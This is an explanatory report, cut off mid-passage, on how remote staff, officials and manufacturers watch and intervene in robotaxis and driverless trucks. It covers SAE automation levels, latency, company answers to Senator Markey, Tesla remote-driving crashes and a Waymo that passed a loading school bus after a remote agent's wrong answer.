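# Vehicle data access and outside control of automated vehicles: who may watch, who may intervene, and what human oversight remains

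## What does it mean to watch or control a car from outside it?

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle whose hardware and software can do the driving for at least part of a trip. Some of these vehicles, known as robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They stay wirelessly connected to the company that runs them, so staff in an office can see the street through the car's cameras and help when the software gets stuck. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven American companies, all of which employ people for this. Others outside the car also have an interest in it, including police officers who want it out of the way, investigators who want its records after a crash, and the manufacturer that writes its software.

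One ordinary situation illustrates most of what these people can do. A robotaxi with a passenger in the back seat comes up behind a delivery van double-parked on a two-way street. The van blocks the lane, so the robotaxi would have to cross a double yellow line into oncoming traffic to get past it. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the industry's standard definitions, used nearly the same example in an interview about those definitions, SAE International's *SAE revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

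### Who has to watch the road

The current definitions are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International, an engineering association, wrote them jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here, and they differ mainly in who has to watch the road.

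At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road the whole time and may have to take over without warning. That person is still driving, even with their hands off the wheel. Wendling placed GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot at this level in 2021. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must respond when the system issues a request to take over. J3016 compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without watching it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the system has to bring the car to a stop by itself if something goes wrong, so anyone on board is a passenger.

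An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. The level describes the role the design gives each party, regardless of what they actually do. For example, someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

This report uses several terms from SAE J3016. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, at Level 3, 4 or 5. The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. It doesn't include choosing the destination, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving in SAE's sense. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, including places, speeds and weather, for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE's examples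 is a system that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings.

The last term, minimal risk condition, means the stable, stopped state to which a person or an ADS brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle can stop in a spot on the shoulder or in the lane it was already in, and the second option bothers some people. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes a four-year effort to add a minimum requirement to the definition. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 and not Level 4. A human driver would also stop briefly behind the van, so whether this applies to the robotaxi in the example depends largely on how long it stays there. The term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which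 SAE International already uses in *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the United Nations' automated-driving rules. SAE also points out there that the rules do not define an unsafe place to stop.

### From reading a car's data to rewriting its software

Watching is the least an outsider can do. Someone in an operations centre sees the van through the robotaxi's front camera, sees that the car's speed is zero, and leaves it alone. This is remote monitoring, and the ADS is driving. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation. They argue that people can monitor well only if they know what they are supposed to react to, which in a control centre means getting ready to advise or to drive. That makes sense for a control centre, but it fits less well for people who can read a car's data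 and cannot move the car.

Remote assistance goes further, but SAE limits it to information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The robotaxi stops behind the van and sends a request. An assistant sees hazard lights and an empty cab on the video and draws a path around the van on a screen. The ADS checks that path against its own sensor data, waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and steers around the van. *Fleet response* (2024), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes several levels of this help. Staff may answer a question about which lane traffic cones have closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

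Under SAE's definition, the ADS is driving throughout remote assistance, but the safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that one could class the car as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds when it is getting help. J3016 gives this argument some support. It counts recognising and classifying objects as part of the dynamic driving task, yet one of its examples of remote assistance is a person who recognises that an object in the road is an empty bag, which the ADS could not do, and instructs the car to proceed.

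The usual answer is that the ADS makes the final decision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes input from the company's remote staff as advice that the system can use or reject. How much protection this offers depends on why the car needed advice. Shi and colleagues point out that an assistant who marks an area as drivable after the ADS has detected an obstacle there may send the car outside its operational design domain, where the ADS cannot reliably avoid collisions. In their view, the assistant therefore has to keep watching. The Office of Senator Markey also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The remote worker made the decisive judgement in that case, even though the ADS controlled the steering and brakes.

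An order is stronger than advice because the ADS must follow it. Remote staff may be able to start a safe stop or deactivate the car. Some researchers call this "remote intervention" and distinguish it from both assistance and driving, but Shi and colleagues count it as assistance when an assistant notices a defect and deactivates the car. Public officials can also intervene. If the van has stopped because of a gas leak and the fire department wants the street empty, an emergency official in California can send the company, not the car, an emergency geofencing message directing its vehicles to leave or avoid the area. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. The ADS still drives, but people outside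 the car decide whether it may be on that street.

In remote driving, a person with a joystick and a video feed drives the robotaxi across the yellow line, past the van and back into its lane. Under J3016, a remote driver can overrule the ADS on steering and speed. Nearly all the companies that answered Senator Markey's office said their staff do not drive cars remotely, but Tesla said its staff can, at up to 10 miles per hour. SAE's definition of a remote driver also includes someone who stands next to a car and holds down a key-fob button while it parks itself at Level 2.

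Whether a remote worker is assisting or driving depends on how the car's software uses the worker's input, not on the equipment at the desk. Shi and colleagues divide the software into stages that sense, plan and act, and ask at which stage the human's input enters. Suppose the worker turns a steering wheel to the left. The worker has assisted if the software takes this as a hint to go around a van, then plans and follows its own path, and has driven if the signal goes straight to the controls that turn the wheels. The test is clear in principle, but applying it takes knowledge of the software, so a police officer on the street or a visitor to the control room could not do it.

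The distinction also affects the car's level of automation. Wendling concluded that a robotaxi is Level 3 if it needs a remote driver to pass the van and Level 4 if it needs only advice. J3016 is slightly less strict. In one of its examples, a remote driver takes a Level 4 delivery vehicle back to its yard, but only after the vehicle has broken down and parked itself, reaching its minimal risk condition without help.

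Changing the software is the most far-reaching power, although it need not affect any trip under way. In an over-the-air update, the manufacturer changes the software through the car's wireless connection. Engineers might shorten the time that robotaxis wait behind a stopped van before going around it, and the next morning every car in the fleet would wait less. Nobody outside is driving the cars, but the manufacturer has in effect changed their driver, because the driver is the ADS and software is part of the ADS.

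### One vocabulary among several

Companies, standards bodies and legislators do not all use these words in the same way. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a British study, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found that the terms were largely undefined and used inconsistently. The British Standards Institution's definition of a "remote operator" at the time included anyone who oversaw some or all of a vehicle's operation from a distance, whether they watched it on a screen or steered it. Five years later, Shi and colleagues still found conflicting definitions. In a paper for a UN working party, "remote management" includes remote driving, while in an academic survey it means only non-driving tasks, such as dispatching cars and talking to passengers.

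California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department aligned its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver with SAE's J3016 after companies objected to its earlier drafts. The match is not exact, because the final rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also allow a remote assistant to alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, whereas SAE defines assistance as help to continue a trip. German law has its own role, the Technical Supervision, a natural person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle or approve its manoeuvres from outside. Shi and colleagues class this person as a remote assistant. SAE's terms may also change, since ISO lists its edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

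So when a company says it has no remote drivers, it is describing who steers the car, not how often its staff step in by other means.

### Where the data goes

The robotaxi's cameras and other sensors pick up the van. Onboard software works out the car's position, identifies the van as an object and predicts whether it will move. An onboard recorder may keep some of this data for investigators. The raw sensor data is too bulky to send directly, so the car encodes it before sending it over a wireless network such as 5G. Software at the company's end decodes it and arranges it for a screen. Waymo's staff see live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of the surroundings as the car's software interprets them, and they can rewind both. If the software misses a cyclist beside the van, the cyclist will appear only in the video.

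Data can pass from the company's servers to third parties such as police, regulators and investigators. Companies that apply to run driverless cars in California must describe what data their remote assistants receive, for example camera feeds and vehicle speed, and how they will share information with first responders and the department after an incident.

The assistant sends instructions back to the car by clicking a few points to the left of the van. Software joins the points into a path, and the car converts the path into a form its planning software can use. Some designs add a check inside the car that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision.

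A person may be able to read a car's data without being able to send it commands, or the reverse. An investigator with a copy of the car's log can study the whole encounter with the van but cannot move the car. An emergency official can clear the street of robotaxis without seeing any camera feeds. Remote staff can usually do both over the same connection, and they lose both abilities when it fails.

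In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider a remote operator guiding a car through a construction site that lies outside the operational design domain of its ADS. Halfway through, the link degrades. The operator can no longer control the car properly, and the ADS was not designed to work there. Braking in a straight line is not a safe default, since some of the same researchers judged it unsafe in earlier simulations of an urban road with another vehicle close behind. Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a system built for that purpose. In the example, a robotaxi that has already crossed the yellow line would need a way to get out of the oncoming lane by itself.

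### The people involved, and when they can act

California's definitions are a useful guide to the parties, though other places define them differently. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but has no role in operating it. The owner or lessee may not be in the car; the state calls this party the "end user" unless it is the manufacturer. "Manufacturer" includes a firm that installs automated driving technology in someone else's vehicle. Remote staff include customer support workers, dispatchers, assistants and remote drivers. Police officers, firefighters, medical crews and emergency dispatchers all count as emergency response officials, who can order cars out of an area. The state's regulator, the DMV, issues the permits. The state uses "driver" only for a person in physical control of the car when it is not in autonomous mode, so a robotaxi that edges around the van by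 itself has no driver in that sense.

Some of these people can act during the trip and others only after it. While the robotaxi is still behind the van, an assistant can tell it to wait and an official can send it away. If it makes an illegal pass, the police can issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The DMV can also restrict the size of the company's fleet, or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. These later measures can't protect anyone who was in the oncoming lane, but they can prevent another such pass, as long as someone has kept the records.

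Human oversight during a trip also tends to start with a request from the car. A human looked at the robotaxi behind the van because it had stopped and sent one. Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor its vehicles but respond to requests from the ADS, and in Germany the Technical Supervision generally does not have to watch continuously either. If the software had misjudged the gap and pulled out without sending a request, probably nobody outside the car would have been watching.

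## What can remote staff do, and how quickly?

When an automated vehicle asks for help, a remote worker usually spends a few seconds on the request before taking one from another vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares this work at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to a dispatcher's job of passing information to a truck driver. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end.

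Aurora and six other companies wrote to Senator Markey's office about their remote staff in February and March 2026. The companies were describing themselves and left out a good deal, but they explained how a request works.

### One request from start to finish

Motional's letter gives the clearest example. A robotaxi arrives at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The ADS detects its own uncertainty, brings the car to a safe stop and sends a request, with a proposed plan, to the company's centre in Las Vegas. An agent there can see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but has no view of the cabin. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear. The ADS checks the road again at the moment of moving and keeps the car stopped if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve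 the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars request help more readily. According to Waymo's letter, a car may send a request as an extra check even when the ADS could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available agent who is certified to handle it. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In the vast majority of cases, the ADS resolves the question before the agent responds. Even when the advice arrives in time, the ADS may wait before acting on it. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. After each request, the agent returns to a pool to wait for the next one.

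Tesla and Zoox organise the work in much the same way. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. Passengers can also ask for help and talk to the operator through the car's audio system. Zoox's staff, called "tacticians", can see what the ADS detects and its planned actions. They may suggest a path but have no way to drive the car.

"Advice" is a slightly misleading word for some of this, because some of it is closer to permission. May Mobility's agents can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour. This lifts a restriction on the ADS, although the ADS still has to check the manoeuvre and can reject it.

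Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's thinking time. The network accounts for little of that. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds (ms) for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad, or roughly 300 and 500 ms for a round trip. If an answer takes five seconds in total, moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save about a fifth of a second.

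A delay of a fifth of a second hardly matters when a car has stopped to request help with a row of traffic cones. But if the car is moving, even the fastest answer would come too late to prevent a crash, since a car at 30 mph covers 67 metres in five seconds. Waymo accordingly says that it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions. The ADS has to keep the car safe while it waits for an answer, and also if none comes. Aurora's trucks, for instance, are supposed to pull off the freeway by themselves if nobody answers.

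The remote agent's view of the scene will be a few seconds old by the time the car acts on the answer. Zoox says its robotaxi would not follow guidance that conflicts with what is on the road. That is plausible for things the automated driving system can detect, such as a pedestrian who has since stepped out, but less plausible for whatever it needed help to recognise.

### Why delay matters more when a person steers

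A remote driver cannot leave the checking to the ADS in the same way. The driver sees the road after a transmission delay, and each steering command takes time to reach the car, so the driver sees the effect of turning the wheel only after a full round trip. A driver who sees no response may turn further than necessary and then have to correct back.

At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres per second. With a round trip of 300 ms, it covers 4.0 metres between the camera capturing a scene and the earliest time a command based on it could arrive. With 500 ms it covers 6.7 metres. A remote driver who needs one second to react adds another 13.4 metres. These examples use Waymo's latencies only as an illustration, since Waymo does not drive its cars remotely and gives sensitivity to latency as a reason.

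Going slower helps a great deal. At 10 mph, the most Tesla allows its remote operators, a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 ms, compared with 27 centimetres at 2 mph.

Much of the concern in Washington about latency goes back to a 2019 conference paper on remote driving by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) cited it in a February letter to the companies for the finding that a latency of 300 ms can reduce driving performance. The office's March report cites the same paper for a stronger claim, that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. This claim needs more evidence, because a person can drive somewhat worse without being dangerous. Neither document specifies whether the 300 ms is one-way or round-trip, which makes it hard to compare with the companies' one-way figures. The report acknowledges that no research has found the latency at which remote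 *assistance* becomes dangerous.

In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) consider why anyone would drive remotely despite the delay, using the case of a driverless truck that runs between depots, mostly on highways. They mainly argue that an assistant can help only once the truck has stopped, and stopping may hold up traffic, whereas a remote driver could take over while the truck is still moving. A remote driver could also cover several miles of road with no lane markings, where an assistant would have to solve one local problem after another. However, assistance needs less bandwidth and works better over a poor connection. Hans and Walter consider it sufficient at a toll or weigh station, where the truck mainly has to follow instructions from people on site.

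The comparison rests on reasoning about use cases, not on trials, and Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving. The claim that assistance requires a stopped vehicle also seems too strong, because Waymo's cars sometimes request help while they can still proceed. But the point about blocked traffic is fair, since a company that rules out remote driving still needs some way to get a stuck car out of the road.

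### Moving a car that is stuck

Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of its Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The team usually deals with collisions, police and towing.

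Tesla's staff can do much more. Tesla's letter lists commands to nudge the car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. If these don't work, a remote operator can take over the driving if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort for rare cases, and argues that it avoids waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to move the car.

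Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that happened while remote operators were driving, all of which Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so a remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 an operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 an operator was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt in Houston, and the damage was minor.

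Crash reports contain only crashes, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how good the operators are. Calculating how often interventions end in a crash would require knowing how often Tesla's operators take over, which Tesla doesn't disclose. Still, Tesla had only about 26 active cars across three Texas cities, by the count Electrek cites. Three such crashes in less than a year from so few cars suggest either that remote takeovers are not so rare or that they go wrong fairly often. More recently, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by remote operators in the federal crash data as of November, though the source is a newsletter critical of Tesla.

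All three crashes happened below the 10 mph limit. The limit probably reduced the damage, but it doesn't help an operator notice an obstacle such as a tree stump. The first two cars also had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August the Austin cars appeared to be running without supervision. Without a monitor, nobody in the car could brake if a remote operator made the same mistake.

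### What Senator Markey asked, and what the companies answered

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey sent letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, each containing 14 questions. Eleven were about remote operation, including what staff may do, where they work, how often they step in, how long the signal takes and how the company screens staff. The other three covered any crash or near-miss in which remote staff played a part, training practices and internal policies. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's agents work overseas. Markey's office published its report on 31 March.

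The most important of the report's five findings is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. May Mobility argued in its letter that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called the data a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its ADS, since the car resolves most of them itself. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the proportion of sessions that end with a human changing the car's driving plan. The senator had asked for that figure too, and it would leave out the requests that Waymo considers unimportant.

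Motional came closest to an answer. About 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by early 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing, but it did not disclose the total number of sessions. The only rate in the correspondence is second-hand and old. Senator Markey's letter mentions a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The two figures may count different kinds of events, and Markey treats the gap as unexplained.

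Tesla's letter does not answer the senator's question about the role of remote staff in crashes. Tesla said that answering some of the senator's questions would reveal trade secrets. Two of the three crashes described above had already happened when Tesla sent the letter. The public learned about them in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports.

Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff, about half, did not hold a US driver's licence. Members of both parties have raised concerns about this. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

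The fourth finding is that latency varies widely and each company has in effect set its own limit. The figures below are one-way latencies, and a dash means neither the letters nor the report gives a number.

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | – |
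| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Tesla's gap is the most obvious, since latency matters most for remote driving. For the other companies, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that every millisecond counts when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. The companies deny that their cars ever rely on guidance in that way. If they are right, a difference of 100 or 200 ms is not very important, and the office's better argument is about lost connections. Several companies say their cars pull over when they lose the connection. The office points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without help, and that a car that has to stop when the connection fails depends on it, at least to finish the trip.

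The office and Waymo also disagree about distance. Waymo says that physical distance matters much less than the route through the network, and that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The office replies that Waymo's own figure for overseas latency is two-thirds higher. Both have a point, because distance explains around half of the extra 100 ms and the rest must come from the network. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Manila is some 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so distance alone accounts for about 55 ms each way.

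The last finding concerns the companies' common defence that remote staff only advise and that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. Motional even said that it has no "remote assistance operators", only "remote vehicle assistance". The office cites the Waymo that illegally passed a school bus as a reason to doubt the defence. Waymo's claim that its agents do not drive has some outside support. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, visited a centre for several days and checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance. It found that Waymo followed the industry's best practice, but an industry consortium wrote that standard, and an audit of procedures cannot show how often the advice is wrong.

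When the report came out, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill. The bill would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications and their connection latency, and would require companies to report more.

### How many cars each person covers

In February 2026 Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. That is about 43 cars per agent, though Waymo treats its actual ratio as confidential. This figure is approximate because some of the cars will be parked or charging, and some of the agents belong to the Event Response Team, which handles collisions. Agents also aren't assigned to particular cars.

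A ratio like this doesn't prove that the cars rarely need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves up to 106 seconds of an agent's time per ride. If a typical session took ten seconds, the agents could handle as many as ten per ride. The true number could be far lower, but the published figures aren't enough to determine it.

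The fleet has since grown to 4,000 cars, according to an October article, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), which also reports a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. With the same 70 agents, there would be 57 cars per agent in a fleet of 4,000 and 286 in a fleet of 20,000. To keep the February ratio with 20,000 cars, Waymo would need around 470 agents on duty. It expects to need fewer because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

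Some California legislators want far fewer robotaxis per remote worker. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the March version of the bill would require at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 if that rule had applied to its whole February fleet, although the bill covers only California. Senator Cortese, who wrote the bill, argues that firefighters and police don't have time to wait for understaffed remote operators.

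One person for every three cars would make sense if the job were to watch them. If the job is to answer requests, the number of people needed depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour and an agent spends 30 seconds on each. That creates 50 hours of work every hour, which 70 agents could handle. If the cars sent twice as many requests, the same agents would face 100 hours of work every hour, and the queue would keep growing. These inputs are invented because the companies have not published the real ones.

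Averages also don't show how long cars wait when many request help at once. If 500 cars all asked at the same moment, with 70 agents free and 30 seconds per answer, the last car would wait three and a half minutes before anyone looked at its request. Zoox says it tracks how busy its tacticians are in real time. When they are overloaded, it can bring in more of them, transfer sessions to another centre or take some robotaxis out of service.

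## How well can a distant person judge a scene?

Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent the company's remote staff a prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same, but there was no crash.

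This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The order of events is probably reliable, because investigators worked from video and the bus carried cameras meant to catch drivers who ignore its stop arms. The NTSB calls its findings preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. It has not said what the agent could see, how long the agent took to answer or why the answer was wrong.

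That may take a while. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, and none had appeared by early December 2026. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is also investigating an incident on 25 March, when a Waymo passed another stopped school bus in Austin.

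### What the recall fixed

Waymo thought it had dealt with its school bus problem two months before the January incident. On 10 December 2025 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo owned all of the vehicles and had already updated their software between 5 and 17 November, so none had to go to a garage.

Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software treated it as blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. The corrective update made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended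 stop arm over keeping out of its way.

In January, by contrast, the car stopped for the bus and moved off only after a person had told it, in effect, that it didn't need to wait. The recall report does not mention remote staff, and the remedy it describes would not obviously stop a car from acting on a wrong answer from them.

Other cars also kept passing buses after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening the query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted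 Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the public can't work out how many began with a remote agent's mistake.

Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation. Koopman observes that most reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus.

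### Why "No" was an easy mistake to make

The prompt asked in a single question whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that it was another kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the agent couldn't see any lights. The NTSB hasn't said whether the agent could answer "I can't tell". If not, an unsure agent had to choose yes or no, and the car received that answer with no indication that the agent was unsure.

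The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting until the bus drives off. A wrong "No" sends it past children who may be about to cross. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are active even though the agent has answered "No". Going ahead makes sense only if

*p* × (cost of wrongly passing) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of waiting for nothing).

If wrongly passing is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, the car should go only when *p* is below about one in 1,000. An agent whose "No" is right 99 times out of 100 would be wrong ten times too often. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, but almost any plausible figure supports the same design, in which the car acts on a "Yes" at once but on a "No" only after a second look. The car could also have waited, since the bus was going to leave anyway.

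The traffic may have misled the agent as well. The Waymo was in the left eastbound lane, facing a bus in the right westbound lane, so the first three cars to pass the bus drove between the two and could have briefly blocked the view. Drivers passing a bus also give the impression that it isn't loading children. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) presents the passing cars as the reason the Waymo requested help. The NTSB gives only the sequence of events, so that explanation remains a guess. Five human drivers passed the bus illegally that morning, so an agent who took their behaviour as a guide would have misjudged the scene.

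Waymo's agents see live video from the outside cameras and can rewind it, but the question was narrow. It directed the agent's attention to one feature of one object, when a wider look at the street would have included students getting on a bus.

Rewinding also takes time. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it judges its agents by correctness and handling time. Both are sensible measures, but together they reward an agent who answers quickly when the scene looks obvious, even though such a scene can be misleading.

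The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possible explanations, that the agent had no US driver's licence or was looking at delayed images. Both seem unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, so they probably had an American licence. A delay of a fraction of a second also matters little when the car is stationary and the stop arms are still out after the answer arrives. The office's third question, why the car followed bad advice, is more important.

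### Does the car filter out dangerous advice?

All seven companies told the senator that it does. According to Waymo's letter, its ADS "is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions", and the company checks this in every software release.

The Austin agent, though, supplied a fact rather than a path. Shi and colleagues count both kinds of help as remote assistance, since a person may classify an object for the ADS or authorise a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed. The two enter the software at different points. The ADS can compare a proposed path with what it perceives, and reject the path if a cyclist is in the way. But if the person's answer changes how the ADS interprets the scene, the ADS may have nothing left to check that answer against, and once it has classified a bus as inactive, it has no reason not to pass it.

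A second gap in the filter is what it counts as dangerous. Checking for a possible collision is easier than checking whether a manoeuvre is legal, and the path past the bus may have been clear when the Waymo took it. Waymo made a similar point about the earlier incidents in its recall report, noting that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while cars drove past buses. But the law makes drivers wait because a child may step out too late for anyone to brake.

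One case is enough to refute the claim that the ADS always ignores dangerous advice. The ADS very likely does catch some bad advice, particularly when following it would lead to an obvious collision. How much bad advice gets through is unknown, because Waymo declined to give the senator its records of incidents in which remote staff played a part, calling them confidential business information. Zoox said its public crash reports would show any such role. That commitment is useful, but it wouldn't cover a case like Austin, where there was no crash to report.

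The companies present the agent and the software as two layers of protection, but each may come to rely too much on the other. The software queries the agent when its confidence is low. The agent knows that the software makes the final decision and usually solves the problem before anyone answers, so the agent might naturally treat an answer as a suggestion that something else will check. Nobody has shown that the Austin agent thought this way.

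A second check also catches fewer errors when it fails for the same reasons as the first. The remote agent looks through the same cameras as the software, at scenes selected for being confusing. Suppose the software has low confidence about an active school bus once in 1,000 encounters, and agents misjudge one ordinary scene in 100. If the selected scenes were ordinary for a human, a car would wrongly pass a bus once in 100,000 encounters. If agents misjudge one in ten of those scenes, the rate becomes one in 10,000. These numbers are invented, but Waymo logs every interaction, so it could calculate the real ones.

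When agents make mistakes, Waymo decertifies them immediately and retrains them before they can return to work. That makes sense if the agent was careless, but if the error came from a two-part question with no way to express doubt, the next agent will face the same problem. Aurora's stated approach seems better on this point, since it investigates how an error happened and may change the tools.

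### A case where the remote agent helped

Eleven days after the Austin incident, an agent in the same Michigan town dealt with a much more serious one, in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school, and was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the street and crossed quickly between two of the waiting vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her with the front right of the car. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and had minor injuries.

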